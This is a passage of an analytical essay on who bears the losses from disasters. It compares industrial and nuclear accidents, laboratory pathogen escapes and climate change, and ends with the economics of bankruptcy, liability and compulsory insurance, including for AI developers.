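The students in this experiment responded to the size of a shared loss. This need not contradict Tan's result or the race experiment, because the students had no rival to beat and no prize for going first. Each contribution also brought the group visibly closer to safety, so individual restraint lowered the common risk, as it does for the leader in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Even at a 90% risk, half the groups failed, although success would have left everyone much better off.

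The two experiments also differ in the number of players, the prize, the target, and whether caution meant paying money or moving slowly, so comparing them can't show what spillover does. A direct test would keep the two-player race and the reckless player's own risk unchanged and vary only γ, the fraction of a safe rival's earnings that a setback destroys. The experimenters would also have to specify in advance whether the survivor of a private disaster inherits the prize. The short-race calculation above predicts that safe play becomes less common as γ rises if the survivor inherits the prize, and that γ makes almost no difference otherwise.

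## Industrial and nuclear accidents and whom they harmed

In the five industrial accidents compared here, no operator bore the whole loss, and the company behind the gas leak at Bhopal bore very little of it. Industrial accidents ought to be good examples of disasters that harm only the actor who caused them, since a plant stays in one place and most poisons thin out as they travel. Most of the demonstrable damage in these five did stay within one region. The actor in each case is the company in charge of the site, except at Chernobyl, where it is the Soviet state.

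| Accident | Operator's loss | Rivals' loss | Bystanders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A new reactor and part of the cleanup bill | Stricter rules for every US reactor | Higher electricity bills and a few days away from home |
| Bhopal, 1984 | One unprofitable plant and a settlement that insurance and reserves mostly covered | No direct damage | Thousands of deaths and hundreds of thousands of injuries |
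| Chernobyl, 1986 | A reactor and years of relief and cleanup costs | No competing operators inside the country | Over 300,000 people moved, thousands of thyroid cancers, fallout abroad |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | About $65 billion | A temporary ban on deepwater drilling | Eleven deaths, and damage to fishing, tourism and wildlife |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Most of its share value and its independence | Levies and long shutdowns | Over 160,000 people displaced, and costs to taxpayers and customers |

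### A meltdown that hardly left the building

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people nearby received an average of 1 millirem of extra radiation, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Even someone who stood at the site boundary throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem extra, roughly the natural background dose there in a year.

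At Three Mile Island, a gas-tight containment building enclosed the reactor and held most of the radioactive material. Most of the radioactive iodine dissolved in water or stuck to metal surfaces before it could escape, according to the encyclopedia article *Three Mile Island accident*. The NRC reports no detectable health effects. Some residents disagree, and InsuranceNewsNet's *After 40 years, Three Mile Island meltdown looms large* mentions a Penn State physician who connects later cancers with the release. More than 100,000 people fled, but most could go home within a week, according to ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*.

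The Three Mile Island meltdown is probably the best candidate for one that harmed only its operator, but it also cost electricity customers money. *TMI Update* (2024), by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says the owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), lost a reactor that had cost $700 million and run for just 90 days. *Financial and Operational Problems at Three Mile Island* (1981), by the GAO, which audits the US government, put the cleanup at about $1 billion. Insurance had paid for nearly all the work done by then. GPU's customers had not yet paid for any cleanup, but they had paid $202 million extra for replacement electricity.

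Ratepayers later paid for the cleanup. They had contributed $900 million towards decommissioning by the time one of the reactor's part-owners sold its share in 2020, according to Johnson in *NJ customers off the hook for cleanup at Three Mile Island*. These households could not switch suppliers because they bought their power from a monopoly. The reactor's manufacturer lost even less than GPU did. GPU had sued it for $4 billion but settled for rebates of up to $37 million, according to *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1983).

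In 1982 the GAO thought GPU was unlikely to go bankrupt, and the company stayed in business until another utility bought it in 2001. The undamaged reactor beside the one in the accident ran until 2019.

### Bhopal: close to the plant and far from the company

Union Carbide India Limited, which was 50.9% owned by the American company Union Carbide Corporation, made pesticides at a plant in Bhopal, a city of around 900,000 people. The plant was losing about $4 million a year, and in 1983 a cost-cutting programme reduced its staff, maintenance and inspections, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development in *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014). By December 1984 the refrigeration for its tanks of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic ingredient, had been off for months, and workers had taken apart the flare meant to burn escaping gas.

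On the night of 2 December, water entered a tank that held 42 tonnes of the chemical. The mixture heated up, a safety valve opened, and about 40 tonnes escaped. Union Carbide blamed a saboteur. Shrivastava replies in *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis* that sabotage would not explain why four separate safety devices failed at once.

The gas was heavier than air, and a temperature inversion, in which warm air sits on top of cooler air, kept it near the ground. A weak wind pushed it into the shantytowns beside the plant. The French ministry gives the affected area as 20 to 50 square kilometres, and Shrivastava writes that the gas stayed within five miles. It had mostly dispersed after two hours, according to Chemistry World. These conditions limited how far the gas travelled but made it more deadly, because a strong wind would have carried it further and diluted it.

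The plant's own alarm sounded at half past midnight, and most of the 120 workers on site escaped upwind. The public siren did not sound until about half past two, after nearly all the gas had leaked out.

Nobody knows how many people died in the Bhopal disaster. The state government puts the number at 3,787. In *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), the Supreme Court of India reproduced government figures that listed 5,479 death cases by October 2022. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Many families buried or cremated their dead before anyone registered the deaths, and researchers lost track of many survivors who moved away. Shrivastava reports that nearly 400,000 people fled at first and that 200,000 fled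 again two weeks later, when engineers used up the remaining chemical.

*Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* (McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2023) suggests that harm from the Bhopal disaster extended far beyond the gas cloud. The study compared people by birth year and distance from the plant. It found fewer boys among children born in 1985 within 100 km of Bhopal, and more cancer among men who had been in the womb there at the time. The cancer result is fragile because it rests on 17 cases among 7,031 men, and an alternative calculation gives an odds ratio of 3.36 with an interval from 0.1 to 111.8. The men also had about two years' less schooling, but this effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people living within 75 km of the plant, which is odd if gas from the plant was the cause.

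### What Bhopal cost Union Carbide

The Indian government sued Union Carbide for about $3.3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million. The parent company paid $425 million and its subsidiary $45 million, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. An analyst quoted in the newspaper's *Union Carbide to Pay India Gas Victims $470 Million* said the company had already set aside $200 million and had $250 million of insurance. According to Broughton, Union Carbide's shares rose 7% on news of the settlement, and bereaved families received an average of $2,200.

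When the government later asked for more compensation, the Supreme Court of India refused. It pointed out that the fund had grown through interest and a stronger dollar, and that the government had once said the compensation was more than the victims were legally due. The judges who approved the settlement also had little leverage, because Union Carbide's assets in India were worth about a billion rupees, or roughly $63 million at the settlement's exchange rate. The government would have had to collect any larger award through American courts.

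The Court made the Indian government, and therefore taxpayers, responsible for any shortfall. By 2010 the government was claiming 17 billion rupees for relief and rehabilitation it had already paid for, more than twice the settlement's original value in rupees.

Union Carbide shrank a great deal, which at first looks like selection. Its share price fell from over $50 to between $32 and $40, and in 1985 a rival, GAF, tried to take it over. To fight off GAF, Union Carbide sold its most profitable division and borrowed nearly $3 billion. Shrivastava reports that by 1992 it was less than half its former size. Dow, a larger competitor, bought it in 2001. *Union Carbides War Bhopal and Beyond*, a feature in Bar and Bench, calls the company's struggle to survive "ultimately unsuccessful".

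But Union Carbide was paid for the divisions it sold. During the restructuring, it gave its shareholders $1.1 billion in cash, more than twice what it and its subsidiary later paid to the victims. The company described 1988 as the best year in its history. Union Carbide might have stayed large if GAF had not bid for it, so it is hard to say how much of the shrinkage was a penalty for the disaster.

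The size of the penalty matters because the worked example at the start assumed that a disaster destroys the reckless firm. Suppose instead that it costs the firm a fraction L of its starting size and leaves the cautious firm unharmed. Caution then gains ground when

p > (g − 1)/(g − 1 + L).

If the reckless firm grows by 50% in a quiet period (g = 1.5), the threshold is 33% for complete ruin, 50% if the firm loses half its size, and 91% if it loses 5%. Broughton puts Union Carbide's combined worth and insurance coverage in 1984 at $10 billion, so the settlement was a loss of about 5%. With losses that small, competition would weed out careless chemical companies only if they had a disaster nearly every period.

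### Chernobyl: one state's reactor and other countries' fallout

The Soviet state designed, built, ran and regulated the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine. Its fourth reactor exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. The reactor had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island, and the fire carried radioactive material high into the air for about ten days. Distance diluted the fallout, and the most dangerous iodine isotope lost half its radioactivity every eight days. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and the governments of the three worst-affected countries, concluded that evacuation also substantially reduced people's exposure.

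*The Chernobyl accident*, by the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), reports that 30 workers died within weeks. The authorities moved about 115,000 people in 1986 and some 220,000 more in later years. All the cases of acute radiation sickness were among plant staff and emergency workers, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. The main proven harm to the public is thyroid cancer in people who were children at the time, many of whom drank contaminated milk. Doctors registered about 20,000 such cases between 1991 and 2015, and UNSCEAR attributes about a quarter of them to radiation, according to UN News's *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site*. Very few of these patients have died.

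The Soviet state lost a reactor at Chernobyl, paid for the evacuation and cleanup, and suffered a lasting humiliation. Mikhail Gorbachev, its leader at the time, later suggested that the accident was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse, though historians can point to plenty of other causes. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its successor states took on much of the cost. Belarus, which had no nuclear power station, has put its losses over thirty years at $235 billion.

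The Chernobyl accident caused smaller losses in other countries than in the Soviet Union, but those countries were less able to avoid them because they had no say over Soviet reactors. Some British farms, more than 2,000 km away, faced restrictions on selling sheep until 2012. The Soviet Union paid no compensation abroad.

### Why nobody agrees on Chernobyl's death toll

In 2006, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that Chernobyl might cause up to 9,000 extra cancer deaths, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. That year, the WHO's cancer research agency estimated 16,000 across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000, and Greenpeace published a figure of 93,000.

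All of these numbers are estimates, because even 9,000 deaths would be nearly invisible in cancer statistics. If one in five of six million people would die of cancer anyway, 9,000 more deaths would raise the total from 1.2 million to 1.209 million. Researchers therefore multiply an estimated dose by an assumed risk. The OECD agency cites a standard figure of 5% per sievert for fatal cancer. If a million people each receive a hundredth of a sievert, their collective dose is 10,000 person-sieverts, which gives a prediction of 500 deaths.

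The estimated death toll depends heavily on whom the researcher includes. The estimate of 9,000 deaths covers the more contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. In 1988, UNSCEAR estimated a collective dose of about 600,000 person-sieverts for the northern hemisphere. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that would mean 30,000 deaths, most of them among people who received tiny doses.

The main disagreement is whether tiny doses kill anyone. The 5% figure assumes that risk is strictly proportional to dose, however small the dose. The OECD agency describes this as a prudent assumption for planning radiation protection, but that is not evidence that it is true. If doses close to natural background do no harm, the predicted deaths outside the former Soviet Union fall almost to zero. If the assumption is right, a large share of the people Chernobyl kills will have lived in countries that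 had nothing to do with it. Baverstock and Williams think official accounts have been too reassuring, partly because the focus on thyroid cancer diverted attention from other possible effects.

### Fukushima and the operator that could not pay

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The wind carried most of the release out over the Pacific, where it dispersed. By 2012, radioactive caesium in the sea near the plant was little above its level before the accident, according to the UN Information Service (2021). UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, found no health damage among residents directly attributable to radiation and expects none large enough to detect. It attributes the many thyroid cancers found in local children to unusually sensitive screening.

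As Japan's Ministry of the Environment notes, UNSCEAR's assessment of the Fukushima nuclear accident leaves out distress, lost homes and lost livelihoods. These made up most of the harm. At the peak, more than 160,000 people were living away from home. Officials in Fukushima prefecture attribute over 2,300 deaths to the strain of displacement and disrupted care, though some of those people had fled the tsunami rather than the radiation.

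The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), faced costs far greater than it could pay. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total at 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion, including 9.2 trillion yen in compensation. TEPCO's shares lost about nine-tenths of their value. In 2012 a state-backed fund invested a trillion yen and took just over half the voting rights, effectively nationalising the company.

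TEPCO's loss of nine-tenths was close to the ruin that selection requires, but the company survived. The state lends it money for compensation interest-free, and TEPCO repays the loans over decades with help from the other nuclear utilities. Letting TEPCO fail would have hurt both Japan's largest city, which needed electricity, and the victims, who needed a company that could keep paying them.

### An oil company that did pay

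On 20 April 2010, gas from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed eleven workers, all employed by BP's contractors. Oil flowed for 87 days, and US government scientists estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels. The oil stayed in the Gulf, where it closed fisheries, kept tourists away and killed wildlife. Dilution, evaporation and oil-eating microbes reduced it over time. Few people had to leave their homes.

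BP put its total cost at around $65 billion, including fines and a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five states. Before adjusting for inflation, that is more than a hundred times the Bhopal settlement, though BP's accident killed far fewer people. BP had assets that American courts could reach, and many of the injured parties were American businesses and governments with good lawyers. The victims at Bhopal were mostly poor, and under Indian law only their government could represent them. An operator's share of the losses from a disaster seems to depend at least as much on who the victims are as on how far the damage spreads.

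BP sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets to cover these costs. It is now smaller than it would otherwise have been, but it never stopped drilling in the Gulf.

### Whether careful operators gained ground

The best natural test of whether accidents harm only the reckless comes from Japan. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi was, and it met a tsunami of similar height. But its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it several metres higher above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency who visited in 2012 found it remarkably undamaged. The accident at TEPCO's Fukushima plant still harmed Tohoku Electric. The government tightened the rules for every reactor in the country, and Onagawa produced no electricity until 2024.

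After Bhopal, Union Carbide fell behind its competitors. In the early 1990s its pre-tax profit per employee was $16,700, compared with $41,200 at Dow, according to Shrivastava. Much of Union Carbide's weakness came from a takeover fight, and nobody has established that Dow was the more careful company before 1984, so the gap doesn't show that caution made Dow more profitable.

Some competitors responded to Bhopal without waiting for selection to weed out reckless firms. Broughton reports that the Indian subsidiary of the British company ICI later devoted 30–40% of its capital spending to environmental projects. The American company DuPont, while planning a nylon plant in Goa, instead negotiated a clause that freed it from all liability for accidents, but local residents kept the plant out.

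Five famous accidents can't show how often careless operators ruin themselves. They are famous because they hurt or frightened so many people, so a larger share of the harm fell on others than is usual. When a fire bankrupts the owner of a small factory and harms no one else, few people outside the town hear of it. Large operators are also the most likely to be rescued or bought. A proper test would follow all the operators in an industry for decades, record how careful each was before any accident, and compare what became of them. It would also have to include hazards other than poisons, oil and radioactive dust, which become weaker as they spread.

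## Laboratory escapes, pandemics and climate change

A virus that passes between people doesn't weaken as it spreads, unlike the gas at Bhopal or the fallout from Chernobyl. Carbon dioxide thins out, but it warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, so living far from the source protects nobody. In a laboratory escape, the actor is the laboratory that handles the pathogen, or the state that runs the laboratory. For climate change, it is usually the country whose power stations, factories and vehicles emit the gas.

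Pathogens have an easy way out of a building, because a worker who catches one may feel well for several days.

### Anthrax downwind of Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent at a Soviet military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk, and nobody replaced it. The plant's machines ran as usual for several hours (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, 2026). *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the mistake to a miscommunication.

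Anthrax spores drifted from the plant over a ceramics factory and the surrounding area. Most of the people who fell ill lived or worked within 4 km of the plant, though animals fell ill up to 60 km away. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* reports that the plant may have released only a few milligrams of spores, and gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. Nobody knows the true number because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

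Inhaled anthrax does not spread between people, so the outbreak ended in about six weeks. It stayed close to its source, but many of the victims were bystanders, such as the factory's workers. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only 13 years later. Until then, the military seems to have faced very few consequences.

### What changes at a reproduction number of one

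The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Suppose one laboratory worker catches a disease with an R of 0.8. On average, that worker infects 0.8 other people, who together infect 0.64 more, and so on. The total, including the worker, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

The same formula gives an average of 2 cases when R is 0.5, 10 cases at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If all cases are equally serious, the worker's share of the expected harm is 1 − R, which is half when R is 0.5, a fifth at 0.8 and a hundredth at 0.99.

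When R, the average number of people each case infects, is above one, the expected total number of cases has no finite limit. At an R of 1.5, a single case leads on average to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about 190,000 in the thirtieth. The outbreak can keep growing until immunity or intervention brings R below one. If a third of the population is immune, for example, a third of the would-be infections fail, and R falls from 1.5 to 1.

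An outbreak with an R of 1.5 can die out by itself, because the first patient may infect nobody. If the number of people each patient infects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent chance events, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out about 42% of the time. It dies out more often when a few patients cause most of the infections.

A low R doesn't guarantee a small disaster either, because a release can infect many people directly. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried *Brucella* bacteria to a nearby institute and the surrounding neighbourhoods. The bacteria rarely pass between people, but Dhawan and colleagues report that the city's health commission had counted 10,528 infections by November 2020. No one is known to have died.

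### Six laboratory infections with SARS

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, infected over 8,000 people in 29 countries and killed 774 before the World Health Organization declared the epidemic over in July 2003. Over the next ten months, six people caught the virus in laboratories.

A student in Singapore caught SARS from contaminated samples that the student believed contained only West Nile virus. The student had contact with 84 people, none of whom fell ill. In Taiwan, a military scientist rushing to catch a flight did a poor job of cleaning up a leaking waste bag and caught SARS. The scientist then travelled to a conference in Singapore but infected no one else.

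The other four infections came from one institute in Beijing. Investigators found no spread from three of them. The fourth patient was a graduate student who did not work with SARS and took a train home while ill. Her mother caught the disease and died, and a nurse caught it and passed it to five other people. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* counts 13 laboratory-linked patients, seven of whom had never been exposed in a laboratory.

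R depends on both the virus and where infected people go. In *Secondary Household Transmission of SARS, Singapore*, Goh, Lee and colleagues (2004) found that the disease infected only 6.2% of 417 household contacts, compared with attack rates of over 50% in hospitals. SARS infections without symptoms were rare, which helped doctors find and isolate patients. The Beijing authorities also quarantined at least 747 people. These measures probably kept R below one, but only one of the six infections had started a chain of transmission that they were needed to stop.

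### The flu strain that had hardly changed

H1N1 influenza viruses stopped circulating in people in 1957. In May 1977 one reappeared in northeastern China, reached the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. It mainly caused mild illness in people under about 21, who were too young to have been exposed to the earlier viruses. Most of the additional deaths were among older people, and estimates of the global toll vary widely.

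The 1977 influenza virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it circulates, so nearly three decades of spread should have altered it a great deal. The obvious explanation is that someone had kept a sample frozen. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* concludes that the most likely origin is a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial.

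Some of the 1977 samples also grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that researchers select for when they make live flu vaccines. Interest in such vaccines had risen after a 1976 outbreak of swine flu at Fort Dix, an American army base. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that experts at a WHO meeting that April urged extreme caution in developing live vaccines from the Fort Dix strain because they might spread.

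Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been an escape, and a historical review, *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, still describes the laboratory theories as unconfirmed. A virus can resemble an old strain without having escaped from a laboratory. In 1995 an outbreak of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300. The virus matched a strain from a local laboratory, so many investigators blamed an escape. Some of them reconsidered when almost unchanged virus turned up again between 2000 and 2003 with no laboratory nearby.

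A natural explanation is less likely for influenza, because biologists know of no way for it to lie dormant for decades. The evidence that somebody stored the 1977 strain is therefore strong, but it doesn't show who stored it, or whether the virus leaked from a laboratory or came from volunteers given a vaccine that hadn't been weakened enough.

A similar mistake in 2005 had no known consequences. Testing kits containing H2N2, a flu virus that had not circulated since 1968, went to laboratories in 18 countries. Health agencies told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

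### When nobody can find the source

The origin of COVID-19 is also in dispute, and neither side has direct proof. Dhawan and colleagues report that the WHO's advisory group on new pathogens considers spread from animals the best-supported hypothesis but cannot exclude a laboratory incident, because it has not received all the information it requested. Supporters of an animal origin point to traces of the virus around stalls that sold wildlife at a market in Wuhan, though infected people could have left these as easily as infected animals. Those who favor a laboratory origin cite the city's coronavirus research and early patients who had no link to the market.

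Uncertainty about the source weakens deterrence. An oil company can hardly deny that its well is leaking, but a virus may travel thousands of kilometres before anyone notices it. Genetic evidence may narrow the search without identifying the source. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British research campus and caused losses of about £200 million. Investigators traced the strain to the site, but the institute and the vaccine company that shared the campus each blamed the other.

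### How often an escape might cause a pandemic

*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that may be highly contagious and deadly and is not currently present in people. The best-known estimate of the danger comes from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby, who put the chance that an accident starts a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year, with a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, this implies an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that a laboratory operates. However, the figure of 2,000 assumes the higher probability, and using the lower one gives 200.

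Hardly any of this expected loss falls on the laboratory. In the worst case, a 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 1.4 billion of the world's eight billion people, the expected toll is 1.4 million deaths a year. If the laboratory's 100 staff are as likely to die as anyone else, they account for less than 0.02 of those deaths.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, started from the same data but allowed for the special precautions in that work. He estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. A number this small is hard to believe because it doesn't allow for errors in the reasoning behind it. If there is one chance in a thousand that the precautions don't work as intended, and the risk in that case is 0.01% a year, that possibility alone implies a pandemic every ten million years, over 3,000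 times as often as Fouchier estimated.

The higher estimates have problems too. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories filed 639 reports of releases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread. About 10,600 people had permission to work with these agents in 2010. If that number was typical, there was roughly one reported infection for every 6,800 worker-years, or 0.015% a year. But a version of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate that uses data from a US research institute puts the chance of a pandemic higher than that, at 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many people with permission may spend little time handling pathogens and some infections probably go unreported. Still, the estimated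 risk depends heavily on which laboratories' accidents are counted.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the risk from accidents in this kind of research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year for the whole United States. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles that estimate to include deliberate misuse and multiplies the result by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Both multipliers are rough assumptions.

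A small yearly risk at each laboratory adds up across many laboratories and years. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* mentions 14 laboratories that in 2017 were modifying deadly bird flu viruses to spread through the air between mammals. If each laboratory independently had a 0.01% chance each year of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 3%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would be 24%.

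### How much of its own climate damage a country suffers

Winds mix carbon dioxide through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Shanghai does as much harm in Texas as a tonne emitted in Houston. Some of the gas stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years. Callahan (2025) describes the damage as separated in both space and time from the emissions that caused it.

Economists call the worldwide damage from one extra tonne the social cost of carbon. The national social cost is the part that falls on one country. That country's own share of the damage it causes is therefore

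own share = national social cost ÷ global social cost.

The share of damage from a country's emissions that falls on the country itself doesn't depend on how much it emits. Large emitters tend to bear a larger share because they also tend to have large economies and populations, and so have more to lose. A tiny country bears almost none of the damage from its own emissions, even if it emits a lot for its size.

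*Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026) estimates national costs for nearly every country. Dividing each by the global total gives the share of the harm from its own emissions that a country bears: 19% for the United States, 12% for China, 6% for India, 3% for the United Kingdom and 0.2% for New Zealand. A poor country's share stays small even if it is vulnerable to climate change. Bangladesh's is about 0.5%.

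Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026) reports that American emissions since 1990 have done over $10 trillion of damage, including nearly $3 trillion in the United States and $500 billion in India.

Other models divide the damage very differently. In *National social cost of carbon*, Hwang and Tol (2025) add up effects on farming, health, water and other sectors and find that China bears nearly half of the net global cost, while India gains slightly because extra carbon dioxide helps its crops grow. *Urban and non-urban contributions to the social cost of carbon* (2024) attributes a larger share to India than to China or the United States in one of its versions, and the largest share to Africa.

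| Estimate | Falls on the United States | Falls on China | Falls on India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, US emissions since 1990 | 29% | not given | 5% |
| Agarwala and Tol, one extra tonne | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Hwang and Tol, one extra tonne | 14% | 46% | a small gain |
| *Urban and non-urban contributions to the social cost of carbon*, one extra tonne | 8% | 10% | 19% |

Two of these estimates share an author, Richard Tol, yet differ almost fourfold on China, so no single percentage deserves much weight. But in every row, most of the damage from each country's emissions falls on other countries.

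### When a fifth of the damage is enough

A country that bears only a small share of the damage it causes can still have a good reason to stop, if the damage is large enough. In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide emitted costs the United States $226 and the European Union $216. They conclude that each would benefit from cutting its emissions by over 80%, even if nobody else did. In The Ink's interview *The new math on climate change*, a researcher involved in this work says that a ton costs the United States about $200, out of $1,000 worldwide, while avoiding a ton through US subsidies costs about $80.

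The American share in that example, about a fifth, is nearly the same as in Agarwala and Tol. But Agarwala and Tol put the global cost at only about $7 per tonne of carbon, in 2005 dollars, so the United States loses roughly 35 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide. The disagreement is about the size of the damage. Bilal and Känzig estimate it from changes in global temperature, and find effects about ten times as large as those in conventional studies, which use local temperature.

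If global damage is $1,000 per tonne, and Agarwala and Tol's shares are right, New Zealand loses about $2 from each tonne it emits and Germany about $42. Neither country would pay $80 to avoid emitting a tonne if it considered only its own losses. The European Union as a whole would, because its losses include the damage that one member does to another. Countries that decide together therefore have more reason to be careful than each has alone.

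### Damage without an accident

Climate change, unlike the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, does not require a mistake. A coal power station that runs exactly as designed for 40 years still emits carbon dioxide every day. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would class this as a commons risk, in which many people know about the harm but keep causing it.

Climate change has no single reckless actor. Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990* also gives the Stanford researchers' damage totals for other emitters, including $8.7 trillion for China and $6.4 trillion for the European Union. The researchers also link $3 trillion of damage by 2020 to oil from one company, Saudi Aramco, but drivers and airlines burned much of that oil. Who counts as reckless also depends on the starting date. The researchers chose 1990 because governments adopted the first global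 climate treaty around then.

As Högner, Nauels and colleagues observe in *Establishing climate accountability through attribution of climate impacts to GHG emissions* (2025), any emitter can point out that everyone else together has emitted far more. They propose comparing each country's share of emissions with its share of the harm. This would show how much of a country's suffering is self-inflicted, not how much of the damage it causes falls within its own borders. An island state with negligible emissions, for example, has caused almost none of its own losses, however severe they are.

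Which countries lose most from climate change depends on their heat, wealth and geography rather than their emissions. Hwang and Tol even find that parts of northern Europe benefit on net at first. As among people who share a lake, there is therefore almost no selection for prudence.

The delay between emission and damage weakens deterrence further. Down To Earth reports that a tonne emitted in 1990 had done about $184 of damage by 2020 and will do ten times as much between 2021 and 2100. Even in the country that burned the fuel, the damage still to come will mostly harm people who were children or not yet born at the time.

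Pathogen escapes usually involve a mistake, but the size of the mistake is a poor guide to the damage. If the plant at Sverdlovsk had been growing a flu virus to which few people were immune, the same missing filter could have started a pandemic. A laboratory can also repeat an error for years with little harm to anyone while it works with agents that don't spread between people, but that record is no evidence that the error would be harmless with an agent that does.

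## Who pays afterwards: bankruptcy, liability, insurance and shared reputation

After a disaster, courts, insurers, governments and investors help decide who pays for it. They made BP bear a large part of the loss from the Deepwater Horizon spill, but made Union Carbide bear very little of the loss from Bhopal. They can also pass losses on to competitors who did nothing wrong. The actor in this section can be any firm, from a small oil driller to an AI developer.

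### A firm can't lose more than it has

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would cost other people $20 billion. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the firm can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk would cut the expected harm by $100 million a year but the firm's expected loss by only $5 million. If the precaution costs $30 million a year, a firm that considers only its own losses won't pay for it.

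Bankruptcy removes the firm, so selection can still favor prudent firms. But it is no worse for a firm that does $20 billion of harm than for one that does $2 billion.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economics of this problem, with AI developers as the main case. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, which did not fund the paper but has a commercial interest in its subject. Limited assets complicate the problem by also making precautions slightly cheaper for a firm's owners, though this hardly matters for rare catastrophes. If the firm goes bankrupt, the money it spent on safety would have gone to the victims anyway, so at a 1% risk of bankruptcy each dollar of safety spending costs the owners 99 cents on average.

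A more important complication is that bankrupt owners lose their future profits as well as their present assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this can make a firm very careful, even more careful than is best for society, if an accident is its most likely cause of bankruptcy. But if the firm is more likely to fail because it doesn't earn enough, spending on safety makes that failure more likely, and the firm takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take.

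The standard remedy is compulsory insurance. Full cover for the $20 billion accident would cost about $200 million a year, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit. If the insurer halves the premium for a firm that halves its risk, the firm saves $100 million a year, which is more than the $30 million precaution costs. The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm gains nothing by insuring against bills it would never have to pay. The insurer also has to monitor how careful the firm is. Otherwise the firm can take less care at the insurer's expense, which economists call moral hazard.

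### What happened when Texas made oil companies insure

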